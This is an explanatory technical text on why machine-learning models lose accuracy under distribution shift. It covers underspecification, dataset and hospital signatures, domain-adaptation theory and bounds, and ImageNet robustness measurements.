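Suppose a model predicts y from two cues, x₁ and x₂, with the formula w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both cues equal y throughout the training domain. Any weights that add up to 1 then give perfect predictions, so no held-out test from that domain, however large, can distinguish a model with weights (1, 0) from one with (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). If x₂ drops to zero in a new domain while x₁ still equals y, the model with weights (1, 0) stays perfect, the one with (0, 1) always predicts zero, and the one with (0.5, 0.5) predicts half the right value.

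D'Amour and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet data with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights and the other chance elements of training. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The fall in the average shows that all the copies perform poorly on pixelated images. The growth in the spread is the evidence for underspecification. The standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to a level that would put the best and worst of 50 copies about ten points apart.

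Across the copies, accuracy on clean photographs had no clear correlation with accuracy on distorted ones, so the ordinary test could not be used to choose between them. How much accuracy varied between copies also depended on the type of shift. The standard deviation was 0.3 points with changes in brightness. On ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings, it was about twice that for ordinary photographs of the same classes. Any two copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of those ordinary photographs, so copies with similar accuracy were getting different images wrong.

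Pretraining on far more data raised accuracy but did not remove the variation between runs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, 30 times. Its accuracy on pixelated photographs averaged 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for the smaller network. Across the 30 runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast and 0.1 on clean ones.

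D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a medical model meant for real use, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions, identical except for the seed used in fine-tuning, performed alike on the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, their AUROCs varied more than on the standard test set, and two versions with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. The test with the new camera used only 287 images, but the researchers checked that the small sample did not easily explain the extra variation. A hospital with that camera could therefore receive a better or worse model depending on an arbitrary seed.

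A shortcut that improves a model's score in the training domain is hard to give up, because removing it makes the model appear worse. Underspecification, where several models score equally well in that domain, can be addressed without lowering the score. A developer can test all of the models under the conditions expected in use and keep the one that does best.

### The marks of collection

The hospitals in the pneumonia study were easy to tell apart because each had its own machines and habits. Large collections of photographs from the web can also be told apart, despite their variety. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested this with a game they called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets and trained a simple classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for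 guessing. When they repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on six image datasets and found that they did poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. Average precision, which is high if a model ranks the pictures with cars above the rest, was 53.4 out of 100 on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5 on the other five. They suggest this happens because collectors choose different scenes, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, annotators draw the boundaries of a category differently, and each dataset has its own sample of things that are not cars. The size of the drop also depended on how hard the other datasets were. A classifier of people trained on ImageNet did better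 on average on the other datasets than on ImageNet, mainly because two of them were very easy.

Datasets have grown enormously since then, but their sources are still recognisable. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with the web image collections YFCC, CC and DataComp, which each hold between 12 million and a billion images. After training on a million images from each, a network named the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45%. As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three, and a network trained to tell the parts apart did no better than guessing on new images.

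Researchers disagree about what the network recognises. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, which they took as a sign that the network was using more than technical traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, reply that these distortions leave one trace intact. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing an image to the network's standard size leaves a faint pattern. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. Networks trained only on the difference between each image and a resized copy of it reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly higher than networks trained on the images themselves.

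Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content into three clusters, using features from DINOv2, a vision backbone pretrained without labels, and no information about which dataset each image came from. The clusters matched the datasets for 47% of images, and they conclude that real differences in content are small. Resizing is clearly a large part of the signal, but clustering probably understates the differences in content. It finds the most prominent groups, such as animals or buildings, and two collections can differ in many smaller ways that don't form separate clusters. A simple classifier using the same features and the dataset labels reached 67%, though some of that could again come from traces of resizing.

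A deployed model can use either a difference in subject or a faint trace of image processing as a shortcut. The hospital experiment suggests that the trace is as dangerous as the difference in subject if it correlates with the answer.

### Pathology backbones that encode the hospital

A pretrained backbone's features can carry marks of where an image came from, even if the backbone was never trained to link diagnoses to hospitals. Liu and He pretrained a network on ImageNet by having it fill in hidden parts of images, froze it, and trained only a final layer to tell YFCC, CC and DataComp apart. Accuracy was 76%, although the backbone had not been trained on images from any of the three datasets.

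A pathology foundation model is a backbone pretrained on large numbers of microscope images of tissue, which laboratories stain and scan differently. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such backbones on 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. They froze each backbone and trained simple classifiers on its features. Classifiers trained on features from the Phikon-v2 backbone identified the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. With features from UNI, another backbone, the figures were 95.6% and 71.3%.

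De Jong and colleagues also measured which of the two has more influence on the features. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

where both counts are totals over all the images. A value above 1 means that similarity depends more on the type of cancer than on the centre. Only one backbone, Virchow2, passed that mark, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 had the value 0.74, lower than the 0.84 of the older Phikon, so a newer version is not necessarily a more robust one.

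These marks caused errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours and examined the misclassified images. If the centre had no influence, about one in five of the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer would come from the same centre as the image. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did. Some images may contain too little tissue detail to identify the cancer, which would lower accuracy for every backbone but wouldn't make the errors cluster by centre.

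Larger training sets seem to help somewhat. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues analysed 20 pathology backbones and found a correlation of 0.69 between training data size and robustness, but none of the 20 was fully robust. Standardising stain colours and then correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy.

### When the input lacks the answer

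Sometimes a model fails because its input doesn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors cannot diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray alone, because the patient must also have suitable symptoms. Two patients with the same X-ray may therefore need different diagnoses. Medical AI researchers call this kind of mistake a contextual error, meaning that the output would suit one setting but is wrong in another because the input omits the relevant difference between them.

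If x is the input and c is the missing context, the best prediction from x alone is an average over the contexts in the training data:

P(y∣x) = Σ P(y∣x, c) · P(c∣x), summed over c

Suppose a certain shadow on the lung means pneumonia in 90% of patients with a fever and 10% of those without. At hospital A, 75% of patients with the shadow have a fever, so 70% of them have pneumonia. At hospital B, 25% have a fever, so 30% have pneumonia. A network trained on X-rays from equal numbers of these patients at each hospital will learn to output 50%, which is wrong at both. Another million X-rays will only bring its output closer to 50%. If the network also received each patient's temperature as an input, the same weights would be right at both hospitals.

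The example also shows why models learn shortcuts in training. If the network can recognise the hospital from the image, it can use the hospital as a proxy for the missing temperature and output 70% at A and 30% at B. At a third hospital, it has no basis for choosing a probability.

Labels or recorded inputs can also change meaning. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This was a looser rule than at NIH or in Indiana, so part of the large difference in pneumonia rates may come from the labelling. A similar problem arose with the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham when researchers judged the same predictions by different official definitions.

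Many models of hospital records use diagnostic codes as inputs or labels, but coding practices vary within a country. A dementia code entered after brain scans and a specialist's examination is more informative to a model than the same code entered during a rushed emergency visit. MGH CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), a summary of two papers by a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a study of dementia codes in American Medicare claims from more than 3,000 counties between 2016 and 2018. The most common dementia code nationally was for unspecified dementia, and patients who first had a specific code for Alzheimer's disease often had an unspecific one at later stays. Coding differed most from the national pattern in counties with more rural residents, more patients eligible for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes)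 and more Black or Hispanic dementia patients.

The claims show that coding practices differ, but not how much accuracy a model loses as a result. MGH CLAI also proposes a correction that gives a prediction less weight when the patient's codes are vague or inconsistent. The correction improved results for all six conditions tested, but the tests used synthetic patient records, and the group says it still needs to be validated on real ones.

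### What more data can repair

More data weakens a shortcut if the new examples break the link between the cue and the answer, as X-rays of pneumonia patients at NIH and of healthy patients at Mount Sinai would. Collecting more data from the same sources in the same proportions leaves the link as strong as it was, though it may help the network learn the real signs of disease better. The camera-trap results fit this account. In a separate set of runs on cropped images of animals, Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the images from each training location. Accuracy at new locations rose from 80.6% to 83.0% with the first doubling, but only to 83.4% with the second.

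Adding new sources of training data should help more, since a network trained on many backgrounds is less likely to rely on any one of them. The evidence is mixed for small numbers of sources. Beery and colleagues saw no steady improvement between two and ten training locations, though they expected the gap to narrow with many more. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on two hospitals had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone had 0.725 and 0.756. The pooled network's AUROC dropped the most outside its training hospitals but was still the highest of the three in Indiana, though that comparison rests on only 39 cases. Choosing the network with the smallest drop would therefore have meant choosing one that performed worse in Indiana.

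More data does not make up for missing context, because every additional X-ray lacks the same temperature reading. It also does not help when a definition has changed, which is a case of concept shift. Someone has to supply the missing measurement or, for a changed definition, labels from the new site.

### When a local cue is worth using

A shortcut that works only in one domain can still be good evidence there. Given the rates in the pneumonia study, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray are about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. A doctor who moved between the two would be right to take this into account. D'Amour and colleagues point out that when such associations exist in the training domain, a model must use them to get the best possible score there. A universal model has to do without these cues or get the same information in another way, so a model specialized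 for one domain can outperform it there without being better at reading images.

Beery and colleagues estimated that a camera-trap classifier needs about 500 training images of a species to reach a given error rate at the locations it was trained on, and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. The factor of twenty is rough because it comes from lines fitted to widely scattered points. Still, for an ecologist whose cameras will stay in place for years, a model trained on images from those locations is the better tool.

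A model's score on test data from its training domain may overstate how useful it is. The pneumonia network trained on data from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but it ranked patients within each hospital no better than a network trained at that hospital alone (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH). Recognising the hospital helped it rank patients at one hospital against patients at the other, a comparison doctors don't need to make.

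A local cue can also disappear when the model goes into use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative only because a doctor had already examined the patient, so they would be missing if the classifier were used before that examination. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%). A network could infer the department from the look of the image and use it to help predict pneumonia, which would work until the hospital replaced its machines. Entering the department as a separate input would give the model the same information in a form that staff can check and correct.

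## When is transfer to a new domain possible in theory?

A developer can sometimes predict and repair a model's loss of accuracy in a new domain using only labelled source data and unlabelled inputs from the new domain. In other cases, no algorithm can do this without labels from the new domain. Learning theory describes when each case holds, mostly for binary classifiers. One quantity in the theory also indicates whether a single model can serve two domains.

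### Reweighting the source data

Covariate shift is the easiest case to repair. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of daytime images and 30% of night images. If 90% of the source images are daytime images, its source error is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. If the target domain is half day and half night, its target error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%, although its error rate on each kind of image is unchanged.

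The developer could have calculated the 16% without target labels, using importance weighting, a method that goes back to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Each source example receives the weight

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

where p_S(x) and p_T(x) are the frequencies of input x in the source and the target. Here the weight is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a daytime image and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night image. Of 1,000 source images, the classifier gets 18 of the 900 daytime ones and 30 of the 100 night ones wrong, and (18 × 0.56 + 30 × 5)/1,000 is 16%. The method works because averaging over the source multiplies each weighted error by p_S(x), which cancels the p_S(x) in the weight and leaves the average over the target.

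In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) use this cancellation to prove that a weighted validation error is an almost unbiased estimate of the target error, whatever the model or training method. The same weights can be used in training, so that errors count most on the examples that matter most in the target. In one experiment, they fitted a straight line to a curved function, with most of the training points to one side of the region where the test points fell, and used validation scores to choose how strongly to weight the training examples. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary validation scores and 0.077 with weighted ones, close to the 0.069 that the best choice would have given.

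Weighting makes the results noisier. A standard rule of thumb for the number of target examples that n weighted source examples are worth is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

which gives 360 for the 1,000 images in the example, because half of the total weight rests on just 100 night images. Sugiyama and colleagues discuss a compromise that raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, the night images carry 25% of the total weight instead of 50%, and the effective number rises to 800. The developer accepts some bias towards daytime in return for less noise.

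If the source has no night images, the night weight would be 0.5 divided by zero, and no weighting of daytime images can show how the classifier performs at night. Sugiyama and colleagues assume that the ratio is always finite, which is hard to satisfy with images. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), two domains are less likely to overlap when their inputs have more dimensions, because the extra dimensions often carry irrelevant detail that distinguishes the domains. The chest X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai are an extreme case. A network can identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from almost perfectly, so a developer moving from one to the other would have to give nearly every source image a weight close to zero.

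Where the source does cover the target, there is a guarantee that needs no target data. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, defines C as the smallest value of p_S(x)/p_T(x) over all inputs that occur in the target. If the right answer to each input is the same in both domains, then

target error ≤ source error / C

In the example, C is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the target error is at most 4.8%/0.2 = 24%. The actual target error is 16%. A model with a source error of 0.1% would have a target error of at most 0.5%. The guarantee loses its value when errors are unavoidable. If even the best model gets 10% of the source examples wrong, the limit is 50%, the error rate of a coin toss.

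### A bound that allows the answers to change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does not assume the right answers stay the same. Let H be the model class, which contains every classifier that an architecture can produce with some setting of its weights. For every model h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h in the source and the target.

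The middle term is half of the HΔH-divergence, which measures how differently two models can disagree in the two domains. For any pair of models h and h′, let P_S(h ≠ h′) be the share of source inputs to which they give different answers, and P_T(h ≠ h′) the share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those shares over all pairs in the class:

d(S, T) = 2 · max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

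The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves on both domains:

λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)], over all h in H

The proof has three steps and uses the model h* that achieves this minimum. ε_T(h, h*) denotes the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
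2. By the definition of the divergence, the two models' rates of disagreement in the two domains differ by at most ½ d(S, T), so ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d(S, T).
3. If the two disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Combining the three gives the bound, because the two errors of h* add up to λ.

The bound can be very loose. In the day and night example, the class might contain two models that agree on every daytime image and disagree on every night image. They would disagree on 10% of the source and 50% of the target, so half the divergence would be 0.4. For a model whose true error on the target is 16%, the bound would then be 44.8% plus λ. A large bound therefore doesn't mean that a model will fail.

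A developer can estimate the first two terms without target labels. The source error comes from labelled source data. To estimate the divergence, the developer trains a classifier to tell unlabelled source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. A simpler version of the divergence, which uses single models instead of pairs, equals 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of the best such classifier on an equal mix of the two. It ranges from 0, when the best classifier can only guess, to 2, when it is always right. For NIH and Mount Sinai it would be almost 2, and the bound would allow any error rate.

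Estimating the divergence from a sample adds another term to the bound, which depends on the flexibility of the model class. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 100 and a million unlabelled images from each domain, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues still adds about 22 percentage points. For a network with millions of weights, it typically adds far more than 100 points. The bound helps identify what can go wrong, but it doesn't give a usable error rate for a modern vision model.

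### λ and the price of a single model

λ cannot be estimated without target labels, and it is also the term that bears most directly on universal models. If it is large, no setting of the weights works well in both domains, however much data the developer collects.

In the previous section's example, a shadow on the lung meant pneumonia in 70% of patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B. A model that is given only the X-ray and always predicts "pneumonia" for the shadow is wrong for 30% of these patients at A and 70% at B. A model that always predicts "no pneumonia" has the reverse error rates. Either way, the two hospitals' error rates add up to 100 percentage points. Two local models would each be wrong for 30% of these patients, for a total of 60 points, so using one model at both hospitals adds 40 points of error.

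An extra input can remove that added error. A model that also receives each patient's temperature is wrong for only 10% of these patients at each hospital, which lowers λ to 20 points. Local models could do no better. So λ depends on the inputs and the model class as well as on the two domains, and a developer who finds that no single model works may be able to get one that does by adding a measurement.

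A few target labels also help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises a mixed error, α × target error + (1 − α) × source error. The mixed error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ), so the shift matters less as α approaches 1. But a few target labels give a noisy estimate of the target error, so it can help to keep some weight on the source. The best α depends on the divergence d(S, T) and the number of examples from each domain.

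### Why matching the features can fail

A network can classify the source perfectly from features that have the same distribution in both domains and still get every target answer wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. Many adaptation methods train networks to produce such features and to classify the source well from them. The bound seems to support this strategy, because the divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

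In the source, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 if x is above −½. In the target, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 if x is below 3/2. The simple rule of answering 1 if x lies between −½ and 3/2 is perfect in both domains, so λ is 0.

If we now add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input, both domains become evenly spread between 0 and 1 and can't be told apart. But the source input −0.2, with the answer 1, and the target input 1.8, with the answer 0, both become 0.8. The two domains now have opposite answers at every point, because the right answer is 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target. Any classifier that uses the transformed inputs is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at each point. Its two error rates always add up to 1, so a classifier that is perfect in the source is wrong about every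 input in the target.

This is consistent with the bound, because the transformation that removed the divergence also raised λ from 0 to 1. A developer without target labels would see that the divergence was gone but would miss the increase in λ.

The example depends on an unlucky transformation, but matching features does harm more generally when label frequencies differ between domains. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier's predictions do too. Suppose the features match perfectly and a classifier is always right at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of X-rays had the pneumonia label. It would predict pneumonia just as often at NIH, where only 1.2% had the label, so at least 33% of its predictions there would be wrong. Predicting pneumonia less often would only move some of those errors to Mount Sinai.

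Zhao and colleagues prove a lower limit that also covers partly matched features:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' label frequencies, and D_Z is the same distance between their feature distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The limit applies whenever D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. For the two hospitals with perfectly matched features, the limit is about 8 percentage points, which is weaker than the 33 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues say that their limit isn't always the tightest. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a case in which matching the features leads to a classifier worse than random guessing, although plain training on the source would have worked on the target.

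Zhao and colleagues also saw the effect in real networks. They trained a feature-matching method to read digits from one collection and tested it on another, using four combinations of three collections (two of handwritten digits and one of house numbers). The frequency of each digit differs between collections. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten training iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. A developer who monitored only source accuracy would have trained well past the best point for the target.

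### What no algorithm can do without target labels

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied algorithms that receive labelled source data and only unlabelled target data. They proved that covariate shift combined with either a small divergence or a low λ does not guarantee success for any such algorithm.

Their example for the first pair places all inputs on a line from 0 to 1. The source contains the points 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all with the answer 0, and the target contains 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, all with the answer 1. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both domains, so no point has different answers in the two. The model class contains every rule that gives 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The divergence is tiny because any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each domain. Yet a rule that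 is right in the source is wrong on nearly all of the target. No algorithm can detect the problem, because the data it receives would be the same if the target answers were 0.

For the second pair, consider again the model with two cues that always agree in the source, and suppose one cue drops to zero in the target. A model that uses only the correct cue would be perfect in both domains, so λ is 0. Unlabelled target data show that one cue has changed, but not which cue gives the right answer. Someone who knows the subject might be able to tell, or a few target labels might be enough to find out.

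The same uncertainty affects importance weighting. Ben-David and colleagues show that two tasks can produce identical training data even though weighting greatly improves the result in one and badly worsens it in the other. This can happen when the model class is too limited to fit the data and the source does not properly cover the target.

Even under strong assumptions, adaptation can require more data than anyone could collect. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner study a case where covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, and the learner knows a very small class of models that contains a perfect one for the target. In the worst case, the number of examples needed still grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so the learner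 would need close to 10¹¹⁸ images.

Natural tasks are more orderly than the worst case, in that similar inputs usually have the same answer and the boundaries between classes tend to run through regions with few inputs. Ben-David's overview gives a guarantee for such tasks. If the source covers the target, an algorithm can give each target input the answer of its nearest neighbour in the source, and its error will shrink as the source grows. The part of the error that depends on sample size falls in proportion to (1/m)^(1/(d+1)), where m is the number of source examples and d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving this part takes 2,048 times as much data. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the developer would need features that describe each image with only a few numbers for the guarantee to be useful.

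### What invariant features leave out

One response to these results is to look for features that have the same relation to the answer in every domain, instead of only matching how often each feature occurs across domains. A model that used only these invariant features would be equally accurate in every domain. But *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (Diaz, Golland and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would be less accurate than it could be.

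Their argument compares how much uncertainty about the answer remains after seeing different inputs. Let X_s be the invariant features and X_u the rest of the image, whose relation to the answer Y varies between domains. If X_u contains any information about the answer that X_s lacks, then in every domain e

H_e(Y∣X_s, X_u) < H(Y∣X_s)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The right-hand side is the same in every domain, and it limits how well a model can do with invariant features alone.

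The inequality supports local models more than universal ones. Its left-hand side is the uncertainty of an ideal predictor that uses the true relation between X_u and the answer in domain e. Because that relation differs between domains, a single model with fixed weights may not be able to use X_u correctly in all of them. Whether such a model benefits from the extra information has to be tested experimentally.

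Diaz and colleagues tested this on six collections of three-dimensional medical scans, where the task was to outline organs, blood vessels or tumours. A frozen backbone supplied features that change little between types of scanner. They trained one set of models on these features alone and another on the features together with the original image. They randomly hid some of the inputs during training to keep the second set from neglecting the stable features in favour of the image. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 100 if the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 if the two do not overlap.

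| Collection and shift | Stable features only | Features and image, nothing hidden | Features and image, half the inputs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Brain tumours, new MRI sequence | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Brain vessels, CT to MRI | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Heart, more severe disease | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, new imaging phase | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
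| Prostate, new hospitals | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

These are scores on validation data. Adding the image without hiding anything made the result worse in three of the six collections, as expected if the models learned shortcuts. With half of the inputs hidden, the combined models beat the stable features alone in five of the six, by 1 to 6 points. So a model with fixed weights can benefit modestly from information that is not invariant. On the final test data, the full method, with the share of hidden inputs tuned for each collection, scored only 46 on brain tumours and 48 on brain vessels, which is far too low for reliable outlines.

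### Does the no-free-lunch theorem forbid universal models?

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that each problem needs its own specialised method. Wolpert's 1996 version concerns learners, which are procedures that take labelled examples and return a rule for labelling other inputs. Every learner's accuracy on inputs outside its training data is exactly 50% when averaged with equal weight over all possible binary classification problems.

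Ten unseen images with two possible labels each can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of right answers. If every set is equally likely, the training examples contain no information about the unseen images, and any ten guesses are right five times on average. The theorem also covers a model with fixed weights, which counts as a learner that ignores its training data.

A second version, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, makes no assumption about how common each problem is. For every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly, although another learner would solve that problem perfectly. This rules out a learner that succeeds on every conceivable problem, but not one that succeeds on every problem people care about.

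Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems do not resemble a uniform draw from all possible problems. They measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. At most one in 512 random strings of bits has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself, so nearly all are incompressible. They prove that on randomly labelled data, a model of limited size cannot do noticeably better than guessing once the dataset is large enough. They then use trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and of tables from various fields. Most of the labels take up far less space than random ones could, so the uniform average in Wolpert's theorem describes almost none of the data that people work with.

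They also argue that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns even in fields far from the one they were designed for. In one experiment, they converted each row of tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into an image, with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition networks on these images. Although the tables have no spatial structure for such networks to exploit, the networks learned rules simple enough that a theoretical guarantee based on compression accounted for most of their accuracy on new rows.

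This convincingly answers the claim that theory requires a different method for each problem. However, the networks were trained separately on each table, so the experiment supports a universal training procedure but doesn't test universal weights. A preference for simple patterns also doesn't protect a model against distribution shift. If the hospital's marker on an X-ray predicts pneumonia in the training data, a rule based on the marker may well be simpler than one based on the lungs.

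### When one model can suffice

No theorem discussed here rules out a model that works with the same weights in every domain of a practical task. Such a model is possible if the training data cover the inputs found in the target domain, the relation between input and answer is stable across domains, and the model has enough capacity to represent that relation everywhere.

With enough capacity, importance weighting becomes unnecessary in principle. Sugiyama and colleagues note that under covariate shift, ordinary training with enough data finds the true relation if the model class contains it. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) presents a more exact result by Ge and colleagues, in which the model's excess error in the target depends on how informative the source is about the weights that matter in the target. If a model has separate weights for day and night images, equally many of each, the formula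 again values 1,000 images from the source in the first example at about 360 target images, so capacity does not make up for the shortage of night images.

Coverage is the main theoretical argument for training on very broad data. If a model is trained on equal amounts of data from 100 hospitals and then used at one of them, C is at least 0.01. A hospital outside the hundred may also be covered if it uses familiar equipment on similar patients. But the guarantee for each hospital is weak. A model with an average error of 1% could be right for every patient at 99 hospitals and wrong for every patient at the last. To guarantee an error of at most 5% at each hospital, the average error would have to be at most 0.05%.

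A developer can look for gaps in coverage with unlabelled images from the new domain, but checking that the relation is stable requires labels, though often only a small number. With 200 labelled images from the half-day, half-night target, the measured error would be 16% with a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the 4.8% error from the source no longer applies.

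## Did training on web images make vision models robust?

In theory, broad training data should make a model more reliable in new places. Image classification is a good test of this. When models trained on web images became prominent in 2021, researchers had already measured how much accuracy drops on new pictures for about two hundred models built for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. They could therefore check whether web training made the drop smaller.

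### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, after developers had scored their models on the same test images for almost a decade. They followed the original method as closely as they could, using photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a given class. Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, of which chance explains about one.

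The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new test set, and the better models lost slightly less accuracy. AlexNet, an early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model in the study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test set, because if years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most.

Recht and colleagues think the cause is a small difference in how people chose the images. They recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it for its class. The new test set averaged 0.73, and models lost an average of 11.8 points on it. Two other sets, drawn from the same pool of photographs, averaged 0.85 and 0.93. Models lost 3.2 points on the first and gained 2.1 on the second. All three sets had correct labels, so the choice of photographs alone moved accuracy by 14 points. But selection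 frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the original test set averaged 0.71, almost the same as the new test set.

### A line that predicts the loss

The new scores were easy to predict from the old ones. For ImageNet models, Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. A network called ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original images, so the line predicts 66.7% on the new ones. It scored 67.0%.

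Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each classifier has a skill s, and its chance of getting an image right is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

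Applying the inverse of Φ (the probit transformation) to the accuracy gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is a linear function of skill. A second test set has its own μ and σ, but its transformed accuracy is also linear in the same skill, so plotting one transformed accuracy against the other gives a straight line.

The model also shows why better classifiers can lose less accuracy. If a harder test set lowers every transformed score by 0.4, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to 81%, while one with 60% falls to 44%. Recht and colleagues present this mechanism as plausible, not established.

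A model that is more accurate on ImageNet will usually be more accurate on shifted images too, so a high score on shifted images doesn't prove that a model copes unusually well with the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore introduced effective robustness:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts

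CLIP, a web-trained model from 2021, scored 76.2% on the original ImageNet images. The line predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% on the new ones. CLIP scored 70.1%, so its effective robustness was 5.7 points. (Taori and colleagues fit the line after a transformation similar to the probit, which would change the figure somewhat.)

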